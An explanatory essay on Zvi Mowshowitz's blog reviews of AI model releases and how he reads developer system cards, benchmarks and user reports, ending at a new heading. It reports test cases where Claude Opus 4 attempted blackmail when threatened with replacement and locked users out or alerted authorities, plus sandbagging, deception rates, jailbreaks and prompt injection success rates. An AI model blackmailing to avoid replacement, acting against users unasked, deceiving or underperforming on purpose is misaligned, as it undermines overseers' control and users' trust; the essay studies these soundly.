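# Zvi Mowshowitz's Model-Release Reviews as Public Safety Assessment

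## What the model-release posts are

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Zvi Mowshowitz* describes him as part of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in careful reasoning and, often, in the dangers of AI. He also founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit think tank that works on American shipping, housing and environmental-review law.

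The blog appears on Substack, with a second copy on WordPress. On its "About" page, Mowshowitz calls it primarily a blog about AI, with usually five posts a week, all free. Paying subscribers get nothing extra. He invites readers to pick the parts they find valuable, since he does not expect anyone to read everything, and the table of contents shows in bold the items he thinks are unusually important. When he prepares a post on a new model, he asks readers for their experiences with it, and the post may quote dozens of their replies.

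When a major developer launches a model, Mowshowitz writes one or more long posts about that model alone. These posts are relevant to AI safety because he works through the developer's safety report, which can exceed 300 pages, and publishes his interpretation within days.

### What a developer publishes on launch day

The most visible document is the announcement, which is a sales pitch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, lists prices, speeds, conditions of access and the model's feats, including formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to organizations it has vetted.

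The announcement comes with a table or chart of the benchmark scores the developer chose to display. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Some benchmarks have answers that a program can check, while others, such as GDPval-AA, rely on a judge to rate finished work.

The longest document, and the most important here, is the system card, the developer's report on its testing of the model, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. Some developers call it a "model card", as Mowshowitz often does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows the range of risks such a report can cover. Its summary begins with tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections it must have. The policy has two thresholds for chemical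 and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the point at which a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the point at which a model can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The card also covers cyberattack, AI that speeds up AI research, and alignment risk, the chance that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had just raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

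Thresholds can determine which protections a developer applies to a model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections, for the first time, because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 makes the model's weights (the numbers that constitute it) harder to steal. It also limits misuse, chiefly through classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, screened for biology, cyberattacks and the development of rival frontier models. When a query triggered one, chat users got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while programmers using the software interface got a refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz put the rate at something like 5%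 of a user's natural queries.

The developer does most of the testing reported in a card, and outsiders do some. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers, tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with the company's low rating for risk from automated AI research. METR also publishes a graph of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mowshowitz's *AI #157*, from early 2026, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours.

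The company makes the final ruling itself. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safety standard applied. A system card is therefore a company's account of its own product and decision, and an outside reader can try to supply the missing independent judgment.

### Release posts and weekly posts

Mowshowitz also writes a numbered weekly roundup of AI news, which is easy to confuse with his model-release posts because both are long and discuss new models. The roundup sorts the week's events under standing headings. *AI #168* opens as usual with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" ("mundane utility" is his phrase for everyday practical usefulness), followed by sections on cases where the models were no use, product upgrades, and benchmarks. A release post covers a single model and judges what it is good for and whether the developer's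 case for releasing it holds up.

Mowshowitz's model-release posts are about as long as his weekly posts, but they give a single model more space. The audio edition of *Claude 4 You* (2025), his first post on Claude Opus 4, runs 119 minutes, and that of *AI #118* (2025), the weekly post from four days later, runs 112. Claude 4 was the big news of the week in *AI #118*, but he covered it there in a short summary at the top that referred readers to the two reviews he had already written.

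Timing distinguishes release posts from weekly posts more clearly. The weekly post normally comes out on a Thursday regardless of the news, while release posts depend on when developers launch models, and launches can crowd out almost everything else. The list of posts on the blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has eleven entries from 9 to 23 April 2026. Six are release posts, three on Claude Mythos Preview and three on Claude Opus 4.7, and two are weekly posts. Other posts are delayed in such periods. In *AI #157*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had "finally" reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, and he still owed readers several other posts.

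### The order of a series, and how it grew

By 2026, Mowshowitz's series on an important model had a settled order, starting with the system card. In his opening post on Fable 5, he called this "the traditional first post on a new frontier model" and left capabilities for the following week. The capabilities post covered the announcement, the benchmarks and user reports. In 2026 he often added a third subject, model welfare, which concerns whether anything can go well or badly for the model and what its developer would then owe it.

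None of this structure existed in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz covered the model in a single post, *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* ("state of the art"), which includes the announcement, the benchmarks, many user reactions and a short reflection on what the launch implied about the pace of progress. The safety part is mainly a complaint that Google had published no system card for him to review.

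Two months later Anthropic published a 123-page system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz remarked that it was almost entirely about safety testing, unlike the slim papers that other laboratories produced late. His first post covered safety and alignment, and his second covered mundane utility. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote three posts. The first covered basic facts, benchmarks and the system card. By then he described starting with the card, after the basic facts, as what he always did. The other two posts covered outside reactions and a synthesis.

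His coverage then shifted toward the card. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, he wrote two posts on the card and one on everything else, which he called the "central review" in *AI #155*. The Mythos Preview series differed because Anthropic withheld the model from the public. After the card, he covered cybersecurity and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to find software flaws, in one post and the model's remaining capabilities in the next. The three Opus 4.7 posts, on 20, 21 and 22 April, covered the card, then capabilities and reactions, then model welfare, and the later series start from this structure.

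| Model | Release | System card | First post | Days between | Posts in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | none at launch | 28 March 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 123 pages | 25 May 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | — | 11 August 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early April 2026, limited users | 244 pages | 9 April 2026 | 8 at most | 3 |
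| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 319 pages | mid-2026 | about 2 or more | 1, with more announced |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | — | 11 November 2026 | 2 | 2 by 16 November |

Two of these rows need explanation. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* gives only early April as the date of Mythos Preview's limited rollout. The page count for its system card comes from Feedbagel's *Critique of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an aggregator's summary of a critical review. The reviewer found that only 7 of the 244 pages were about why the model was too dangerous to release, so a long card is not necessarily informative. Mowshowitz's first post on Fable 5 discusses a change that Anthropic made two days after launch, so the post can't have come out much earlier than that.

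Where both dates are exact, the gap is two to four days, and it did not widen as the cards grew. At two minutes a page, the Fable 5 card alone would take more than ten hours to read. Mowshowitz copes by reading for differences. Anthropic had published very similar documents for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so in the Fable 5 post he told readers that he would gloss over whatever had not much changed. He added that at 319 pages, there comes a point where one has to say "okay sure" and skip things. By November this was his stated method, and he wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had done a lot of these cards and would therefore focus on what was new. This is sensible for someone who has read all the earlier cards, though it depends on those earlier readings having been right. It is also harder on a newcomer, who will find that the section on model training is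 one sentence saying nothing meaningful has changed.

In the Fable 5.2 series he handled model welfare a little differently, putting the findings from the card's own welfare assessment at the end of the first post because they held few surprises. He wrote that there would still be a lot to say about welfare. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the second post, followed five days later and covered the official pitch, the benchmarks and advice on which model to choose for which job.

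A card post mostly follows the order of the developer's document. The first Fable 5.2 post has 37 headings, and 29 of them carry the number of the matching section in Anthropic's card, from model training (1) to whether the model can control its own written reasoning (6.6.4.9). Under each heading, Mowshowitz typically quotes or paraphrases a passage and then comments on it, sometimes in a few words and sometimes at essay length. Readers can check his comments against the card section by section, which is an advantage over a review that gives only conclusions. He departs from the card's order when something seems urgent. The Fable 5 post starts with the classifiers, because users were angry about them that week, and then turns to the card's own summary.

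### How Mowshowitz works

Mowshowitz's stated reasons for writing apply to the blog as a whole. On the "About" page, he says he covers catastrophic and existential risk from AI because he thinks it is important, and he hopes readers who come for the practical material will stay to read about these risks. In the Gemini post, he comes closest to explaining why he wants a safety report for every major model. He wrote that the problem was not knowing whether the model was dangerous, in response to others who had called Google's silence a bad norm but not yet a danger.

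He now considers himself a journalist, but his rules are kinder to sources than usual. Sources can ask for confidentiality even after speaking, and he will honour the request, though he won't withdraw what he has already published. His blog income comes from voluntary subscriptions. He also consults at $1,000 an hour, or $500 for some non-commercial projects, and accepts commissions for posts. A post takes him about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, and longer if it needs research.

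Mowshowitz says he can't fully fact-check his posts because of what he calls a "speed premium", the cost of verification, and his wish to keep everything free. He expects errors and is unsure whether he makes too many or too few. He corrects the online version often enough that he advises readers of the email edition to click through. He also edits quotations by fixing typos, moving paragraph breaks and condensing. He marks cuts with an ellipsis but leaves most other changes unmarked. This hardly matters for a casual reader, but someone who wants to cite a system card through one of his posts should go back to the card, as he recommends.

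Mowshowitz gets some of his evidence by publicly asking readers for it. In *AI #153* he announced a coming post on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and asked for reactions in the comments to consider for the post. For Claude Opus 4, he asked on Twitter for cases where the new classifiers had blocked a harmless request. He got a few, the first of which was a joke about a meth lab. He took another, from someone reading scientific documents, more seriously.

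Mowshowitz also uses the models he reviews to help write the posts. Fable 5's safeguards kept it from answering questions about its own system card, so he used Opus 4.8 for that and had Fable help with the draft. By November 2026 he was editing with Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, unless he was in a hurry. All three models are made by Anthropic, the company whose system cards he reads most closely. He mentions using them in passing, as a matter of convenience. Using them gives him long daily experience of the models he reviews, but it also means that some of his help in judging Anthropic's safety claims comes from Anthropic's own software.

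## How Mowshowitz reads a system card

Mowshowitz writes while he reads the card. Near the top of *Claude Mythos*, his April 2026 post on the Mythos Preview card, he predicts that Anthropic's tests would miss serious misalignment in a sufficiently advanced model. He promises to edit the passage if later pages change his mind. He also lists, by number, the sections he is leaving for later posts.

Mowshowitz follows roughly the same steps in each section. He quotes a finding, often with Anthropic's own caveats, and compares it with the previous card. If the number has changed much, he works out what it would mean for someone using or attacking the model, and looks for related information that should be there but is missing. He then agrees or disagrees, usually saying how sure he is.

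The missing item is often a follow-up investigation. On one automated biology test, Mythos Preview scored below two older and weaker Claude models. That could be noise or sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz wrote that the card's next line should have described an investigation into sandbagging but did not. He doesn't suspect sandbagging every time a score falls. When some research scores also dropped, he attributed this partly to small samples.

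In other cases he wants a cut-off. For Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic's graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had produced with it in a biology exercise, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, the higher biology threshold, but asked what number would have crossed it. Unless the developer names that number, readers can see scores rise from card to card but can't tell how close a model is to the threshold. He described all judgments of this kind as "a function of vibes", though he thought they were mostly right. On the same card, he also agreed "tentatively" that misalignment risk was low, but disagreed with Anthropic on automated research.

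### The Claude Opus 4 card

*Claude 4 You*, from May 2025, applies the method to the system card that accompanied Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. Mowshowitz approved of the decision without reservation: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in."

His reason is that a company can always relax an unnecessary protection but can't always add a needed one in time. He thinks that a company that never finds its security excessive doesn't have enough. He thought Anthropic would probably conclude that Opus 4 had not needed ASL-3 yet, and he wrote in advance that stepping back down would mean the system was working as designed.

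Mowshowitz approved of the decision but did not trust the safeguards. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules, and a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had beaten the basic protections on the first day. Anthropic cared most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on question after question, but kept its detailed reasons secret. In Mowshowitz's reconstruction of those reasons, a dangerous project takes many steps, so a modest chance of detection at each one adds up. (If the chance is one in ten, an attacker has about a 12% chance of getting through twenty steps unnoticed.) Without a universal jailbreak, the attacker must also do fresh work for every step. Mowshowitz then reported that FAR AI, a safety research group, had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. He still concluded that it "probably works out" for now, which seems generous, since the reconstructed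 argument depends heavily on universal jailbreaks being hard to find.

He was more critical of the security rules. Nine days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights from theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this because the exemption might cover a great many employees, and Mowshowitz mostly agreed with him. Even if the change was fine on its merits, Mowshowitz objected to the timing, because it looked as though Anthropic had found it could not meet its own standard in time. He also asked whether the company had already been out of compliance, since a model's weights need protecting from the moment they exist, not only from its release. He credited Anthropic with keeping a public log of changes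 to the policy.

Mowshowitz judged the card's prompt injection results by how often attacks still succeeded rather than by how much the models had improved. A prompt injection is a hidden instruction, on a web page for example, that hijacks an AI agent when the agent reads it. Anthropic presented Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as modest improvements on Sonnet 3.7 across its tests of agent misuse, which included prompt injection. Mowshowitz noted that this still left "at least an 11% attack success rate", which he called "whitelist territory", meaning that a user should let the agent visit only approved sources. The success rate does matter more than the improvement here, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had an 11% chance, at least one of six would succeed about half the time. However, the 11% comes from Anthropic's test attacks, and most ordinary web pages contain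 no attack.

He also noticed that Anthropic's chart of how often the new models refused harmless requests had no line for Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards running, which is how customers would get it. The reported rates were so low that the error bars extended below zero. But the safeguards' classifiers were the most likely source of new false refusals, and Mowshowitz asked for the figure. He was more lenient about the tests of long conversations, where Anthropic said results were similar to the previous model's but gave no numerical comparison. He said he was disappointed but trusted Anthropic on the point. A reader who trusts the company less would have to count both omissions as gaps.

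The post opens by defending Anthropic over two findings that had caused an uproar. In one kind of test, testers gave Opus 4 tools, told it to take initiative and showed it an apparent crime, such as faked data in a drug study. It sometimes tried to alert the authorities or lock the user out. In another, they threatened to replace the model, gave it compromising material about a developer and left it no other options, and it attempted blackmail. Mowshowitz called the blackmail a warning sign for the future, but argued that critics were presenting contrived corner cases as normal behaviour, that rival models did the same things, and that Anthropic was being blamed because it had looked for such behaviour and published what it found. He quoted David Manheim's comparison with a car company that is the only one to track the deaths its cars cause, and so would look the most dangerous and have the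 clearest incentive to improve.

The point about incentives is good, and it holds whatever the rates are. His evidence about rival models is weaker. Users had coaxed similar whistleblowing out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini, which shows that those models could do it but not how often they would. He gave no measurements to support his claim that o3 would resort to blackmail with far less provocation.

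### From four failures to two per cent

Mowshowitz sometimes infers more from a number than the developer does. In one biology trial on the Mythos Preview card, participants wrote plans for a difficult task. Anthropic reported an average of about ten critical failures per plan in the control group, about five for people using Opus, and about four for people using Mythos Preview.

One critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, which Mowshowitz called an O-ring problem, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An average of four still looks like a clear fail, but the more useful measure is how often a plan has no critical failures, which the average does not show directly. He estimated that with a mean of four, a plan should succeed "~2% of the time", and added that someone with unlimited attempts would be "starting to have a problem".

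He does not show his working, but the figure matches a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ:

| Average failures per plan | Chance of no failures | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 150 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 in 55 |

Lowering the average number of failures by one multiplies the chance of a clean plan by e, about 2.7, so going from five to four nearly triples the expected successes. At 1.8% a try, someone would have even odds of getting at least one clean plan in 38 independent attempts.

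The 2% estimate depends on the failures being independent and the plans being alike. Suppose every plan contains the same error, because the model and its users both lack some piece of information, plus an average of three random errors. The mean is still four, but no attempt can succeed. Mowshowitz wrote that success might never come if some failures always happen. The estimate can also be too low. If half the plans average one failure and the other half average seven, the mean is again four, yet about 18% of plans have none. The 2% is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Counting the plans with no critical failures would give a better estimate than the formula.

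### The automated R&D threshold

The November dissent came at the end of an argument that had run through several cards. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research and development (R&D), and Anthropic calls the associated risk Autonomy Threat Model 2 in the cards. In April 2026, "dramatically" meant doubling the rate of progress.

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely around an average of about 4×. Anthropic argued that this was far from enough to double the rate of progress, because research also needs other things, such as computing power, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the observed uplift. Mowshowitz took this to mean a productivity gain of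 about 40×, and asked whether Anthropic meant to worry remarkably little before then. On a simple model in which progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, if a 40× gain doubles progress, a 4× gain speeds it up by about 30%. Anthropic's reasoning was thus compatible with a real speed-up of that size.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the model's capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend. It attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but said it was less confident than before. Mowshowitz thought the company was probably right but treated its loss of confidence as important news in itself.

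Staff surveys are weak evidence here. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its past research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

By the time of the Mythos 5 card in June, Anthropic had also stopped relying on its automated research tests, because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. According to Mowshowitz, the company now relied mainly on the claim that the model could not substitute for its engineers and was not close to doing so. He called this "mostly a vibe check". METR (2026), an outside tester, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend. It judged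 that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". Mowshowitz believed this but thought it "a hell of a threshold"; a model could fall short of it and still speed up research a great deal.

He also pointed out a tension in Anthropic's position. The company was blocking Fable 5 users from working on rival frontier models and described this as partly a safety measure. It therefore took seriously how much the model could help other people's AI research, yet found that its own use of the model fell short of the threshold.

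Anthropic then changed its threshold for automated AI R&D, as described in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so the June and November findings do not rest on exactly the same test. The factor of two remained central. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the public wording as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR was able to read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording matched the central estimate but omitted this uncertainty. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk as low, on the grounds that the model remained well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends.

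On 5 November came METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal with the method, as do the earlier ones that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from Anthropic's cards. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

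| Estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card, about six weeks earlier | at least 1.5× | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's Haiku card | about 1.7× | Mowshowitz |
| METR, growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4× | Bot Mutiny |
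| METR, overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise | Bot Mutiny |

Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and found that the threshold was still not met. Mowshowitz responded under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". He began with METR's estimate, which he reported as a speedup of about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3, in research at Anthropic.

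That wording overstates the measurement. The 1.9× figure describes how fast benchmark scores are rising, and scores can rise faster for reasons other than faster research. Two days earlier, Mowshowitz had written, more accurately, that *capabilities* were advancing at about twice the old rate. The difference matters because Anthropic had said in April that it would treat an acceleration as dangerous only if AI was causing it and it extended beyond model scores to the general pace of progress.

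METR's evidence on the cause favours Mowshowitz, though not decisively. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the acceleration is a doubling, AI's share is a speed-up of about 1.7× or 1.8×, a little under the threshold. It is harder to say whether the gain carries over to other work, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

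METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the full case was stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, in support of his conclusion. She said that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

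The Mythos 5.2 card does contain a METR assessment that sounds closer to Anthropic's view. METR (2026) considers it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model can fully automate AI R&D. But METR made those observations on 23 September, mostly through ordinary software access and before finishing its longer investigation, and it directs readers to the later report for its broader understanding. Full automation is also the very high threshold that Mowshowitz had complained about in June.

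Anthropic could have conceded that the model had crossed the threshold without calling it dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes nearly that position on the models of mid-July, finding that catastrophic risk was low and that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning line. The published figures do not prove that Anthropic had crossed it by November, but they make it very hard to rule out. In May 2025, difficulty ruling out a threshold had been enough for Anthropic to turn on ASL-3.

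## How he weighs benchmarks and user reports

After reviewing the system card, Mowshowitz assesses what a model can do using the developer's benchmarks, other people's benchmarks, replies to his requests on Twitter, quoted testimonials and his own use. A different person or group selects each kind of evidence, which affects how far a reader should trust it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Developers choose which of their own benchmark results to show. Mowshowitz wrote of Google's charts for Gemini 2.5 Pro that "one always has to watch out for selection," but added that they still looked very strong. OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5 gave no scores for other companies' models, so he had to look elsewhere for most comparisons, and he called the result "kind of hype". Launch charts are most useful for comparing a model with its predecessors, since the developer has usually tested both in the same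 way.

Developers don't choose the tests in outside benchmarking, but the results arrive later. Four days after GPT-5's launch, Mowshowitz complained that outside testers had been slow. One early outside result was less favorable to GPT-5 than OpenAI's own figures. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, OpenAI reported a virtual tie between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI, a research group, measured 63% for Opus 4.1 and 59% for GPT-5 at medium effort. Using OpenAI's figures for the gain from extra effort, Mowshowitz estimated that GPT-5 would reach about 61% at its high setting, still slightly behind Opus 4.1.

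Replies to Mowshowitz on Twitter come from followers who choose to answer. In May 2025, he collected a few false alarms from Claude Opus 4's classifiers this way. One genuine case is enough to prove that the classifiers sometimes block harmless work. But he couldn't use such cases, however many he collected, to estimate the false-refusal rate missing from Anthropic's card, because nobody knows how many harmless requests his followers had made, and people whose requests went through had no reason to reply.

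Testimonials are weaker evidence still, since the developer picks the customers it quotes. Mowshowitz remarked that those for Claude Fable 5.2 were "still AI-written", though he found them scarier and more substantial than they used to be. He also cited Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI and had used the model before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that the model is "almost" there. Mollick is independent of Anthropic and describes the model's gaps as well as its achievements. But one of his tests was to ask the model for the most impressive thing it could make, and the result is little guide to how it performs in ordinary use.

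Mowshowitz knows the evidence from his own use of a model best, and he will notice failures that no benchmark covers. But this is one person's experience, mostly of writing and editing, and he knows which model he is judging.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

In March 2025, Mowshowitz said Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model to use for reasoning or "raw intelligence". He still preferred Claude for conversation and for coding that wasn't especially tricky, and GPT-4o for images.

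One of his reasons was Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Gemini led its main ranking by 40 Elo points. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of *d* points gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so voters would prefer Gemini to the runner-up about 56% of the time. That is a large gap between top models, but most users would struggle to notice it in a handful of chats. Votes also reflect taste. Mowshowitz thought Arena badly undervalued Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini's lead impressed him more because he found Gemini preachy and unfriendly.

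The replies to his request were the most strongly positive he had seen in any reaction thread. Comparing threads in this way is more useful than counting the compliments in one of them. His followers may be more enthusiastic about AI than most people, but they were presumably about as enthusiastic at the previous launch, so a warmer response is some evidence about the model. He also gave weight to reports that Gemini was the first model to manage a particular task. For example, the programmer Matt Heard had asked several models to fix code that was failing its tests. Gemini checked the tests against the published standard for floating-point arithmetic and concluded that they were wrong, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high had assumed they were right.

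Mowshowitz said he printed the replies with very little selection, and one person's praise appears twice. He included replies from disappointed users, including one whose story had a watchmaker who employed astrophysicists, a detail Gemini defended when challenged. He also pointed out that the comparisons were unfair in one respect, because many people had written custom instructions for Claude and ChatGPT but not yet for Gemini.

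All this supports a verdict on the model's usefulness but not on its safety, and Google had published no system card. Thomas Woodside, whom Mowshowitz quoted, noted that Anthropic had reported that its latest model improved people's performance on a biological-weapons test by a factor of 2.1, and had said that the risk was acceptable below 2.8. If Google had a similar limit, its stronger model might already exceed it, and outsiders could not tell. Programmers' praise can't settle that question, because ordinary users don't run such tests and shouldn't. Mowshowitz attributed the missing system card to "operational incompetence" and also thought it was bad marketing.

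Another commentator in the post suggested that Google was breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In April 2025, Fortune covered the missing report and Google's denial that it had broken any commitments. Google then published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called "meager". Anthropic's card for Opus 4, published a month later, was about twenty times as long. Google's documents for Gemini 3, published in November 2025, were fuller, and Mowshowitz reviewed them in a separate post.

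### GPT-5 and the "Reverse DeepSeek Moment"

GPT-5 was harder to judge from user reports because it was several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, a slower "thinking" model took harder ones, and an automatic router chose between them. A more expensive Pro version was also available. Mowshowitz pointed out that a user who got a bad answer might not know whether the model was poor or the router had picked the wrong one.

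Mowshowitz opens his first post on GPT-5 by calling it "a good, but not great, model". He closes by warning that benchmarks and the system card can't show how good it is in practice, and that finding out will take time because people have to learn to use it.

The card reported that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged 2.1% of the thinking model's responses as deceptive, down from 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. On OpenAI's test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. Mowshowitz said he didn't much trust a rate as low as 2.1% from a monitor that inaccurate. On those figures, however, the false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out (2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%). His doubt matters more if deception is rarer in real use than in the test set, since false alarms would then make up more of the flags. His better objection was that OpenAI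 had trained the model to admit when a task was impossible and then measured the improvement on impossible tasks, which he compared to training on the test. A model trained this way might be no more honest on other kinds of tasks.

He also found the prompt injection results odd. A single attack succeeded 6% of the time and ten attempts succeeded 56.8% of the time, but ten independent attempts at 6% should succeed only about 46% of the time. He asked GPT-5 to explain, and inferred from its answer that the model under review was weak against attackers who keep adjusting their approach. The arithmetic supports an explanation of this kind. If some targets were just easier than others, the figure for ten attempts would be below 46%, so later attempts must have succeeded more often than the first.

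User reactions were mixed at first, and Mowshowitz discounted many of the complaints. Some were about rate limits or the loss of older models, problems OpenAI quickly addressed. Others came from people who had used the fast model for jobs that needed the thinking one. Allowing for this, he saw the thinking model as o3 with far less lying, which he considered a big improvement. Discounting complaints like these is reasonable, though the same approach could be used to dismiss bad reviews of almost any model. The card gave his view some support, showing far fewer false claims on most tests but only slightly fewer on SimpleQA.

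The last post in the series discusses how other people interpreted GPT-5's launch. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its r1 model, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Mowshowitz thought r1 was good but well behind the best models. He called GPT-5's launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because he thought the same kinds of confusion had led people to underrate a model that was at or near the top of its class.

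Mowshowitz gave several reasons why GPT-5 seemed like a smaller advance than it was. The name invited comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most people used the fast version, which OpenAI had built to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of users. A smarter model has little room to do better on simple questions, so progress looks slower in that version than in the thinking and Pro versions. OpenAI also had stronger models it had not released. Yet he wrote that officials in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry. He feared that they would stop preparing for AGI and would sell China more advanced chips.

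Later evidence strongly supports him on progress. METR had estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than six times as long. In August 2025 GPT-5 set a record of 24.8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the 2026 model of that name scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set. AI agents have also improved at paid work, though from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

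Mowshowitz thought progress might still stall. He had not promised any of this, and said only that it was "crazy" to claim to know that AGI was far off. That standard would have been right even if the next year had gone worse.

His claim about Washington is harder to test, because better models don't show what officials believed in August 2025 or why. His main evidence was what David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued publicly. But Mowshowitz wrote that Sacks had been saying the same thing since joining the administration, and that GPT-5 was only "the latest talking point". If so, a smoother launch might have changed chip policy very little.

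### Fable 5.2 and Epoch's test on real work

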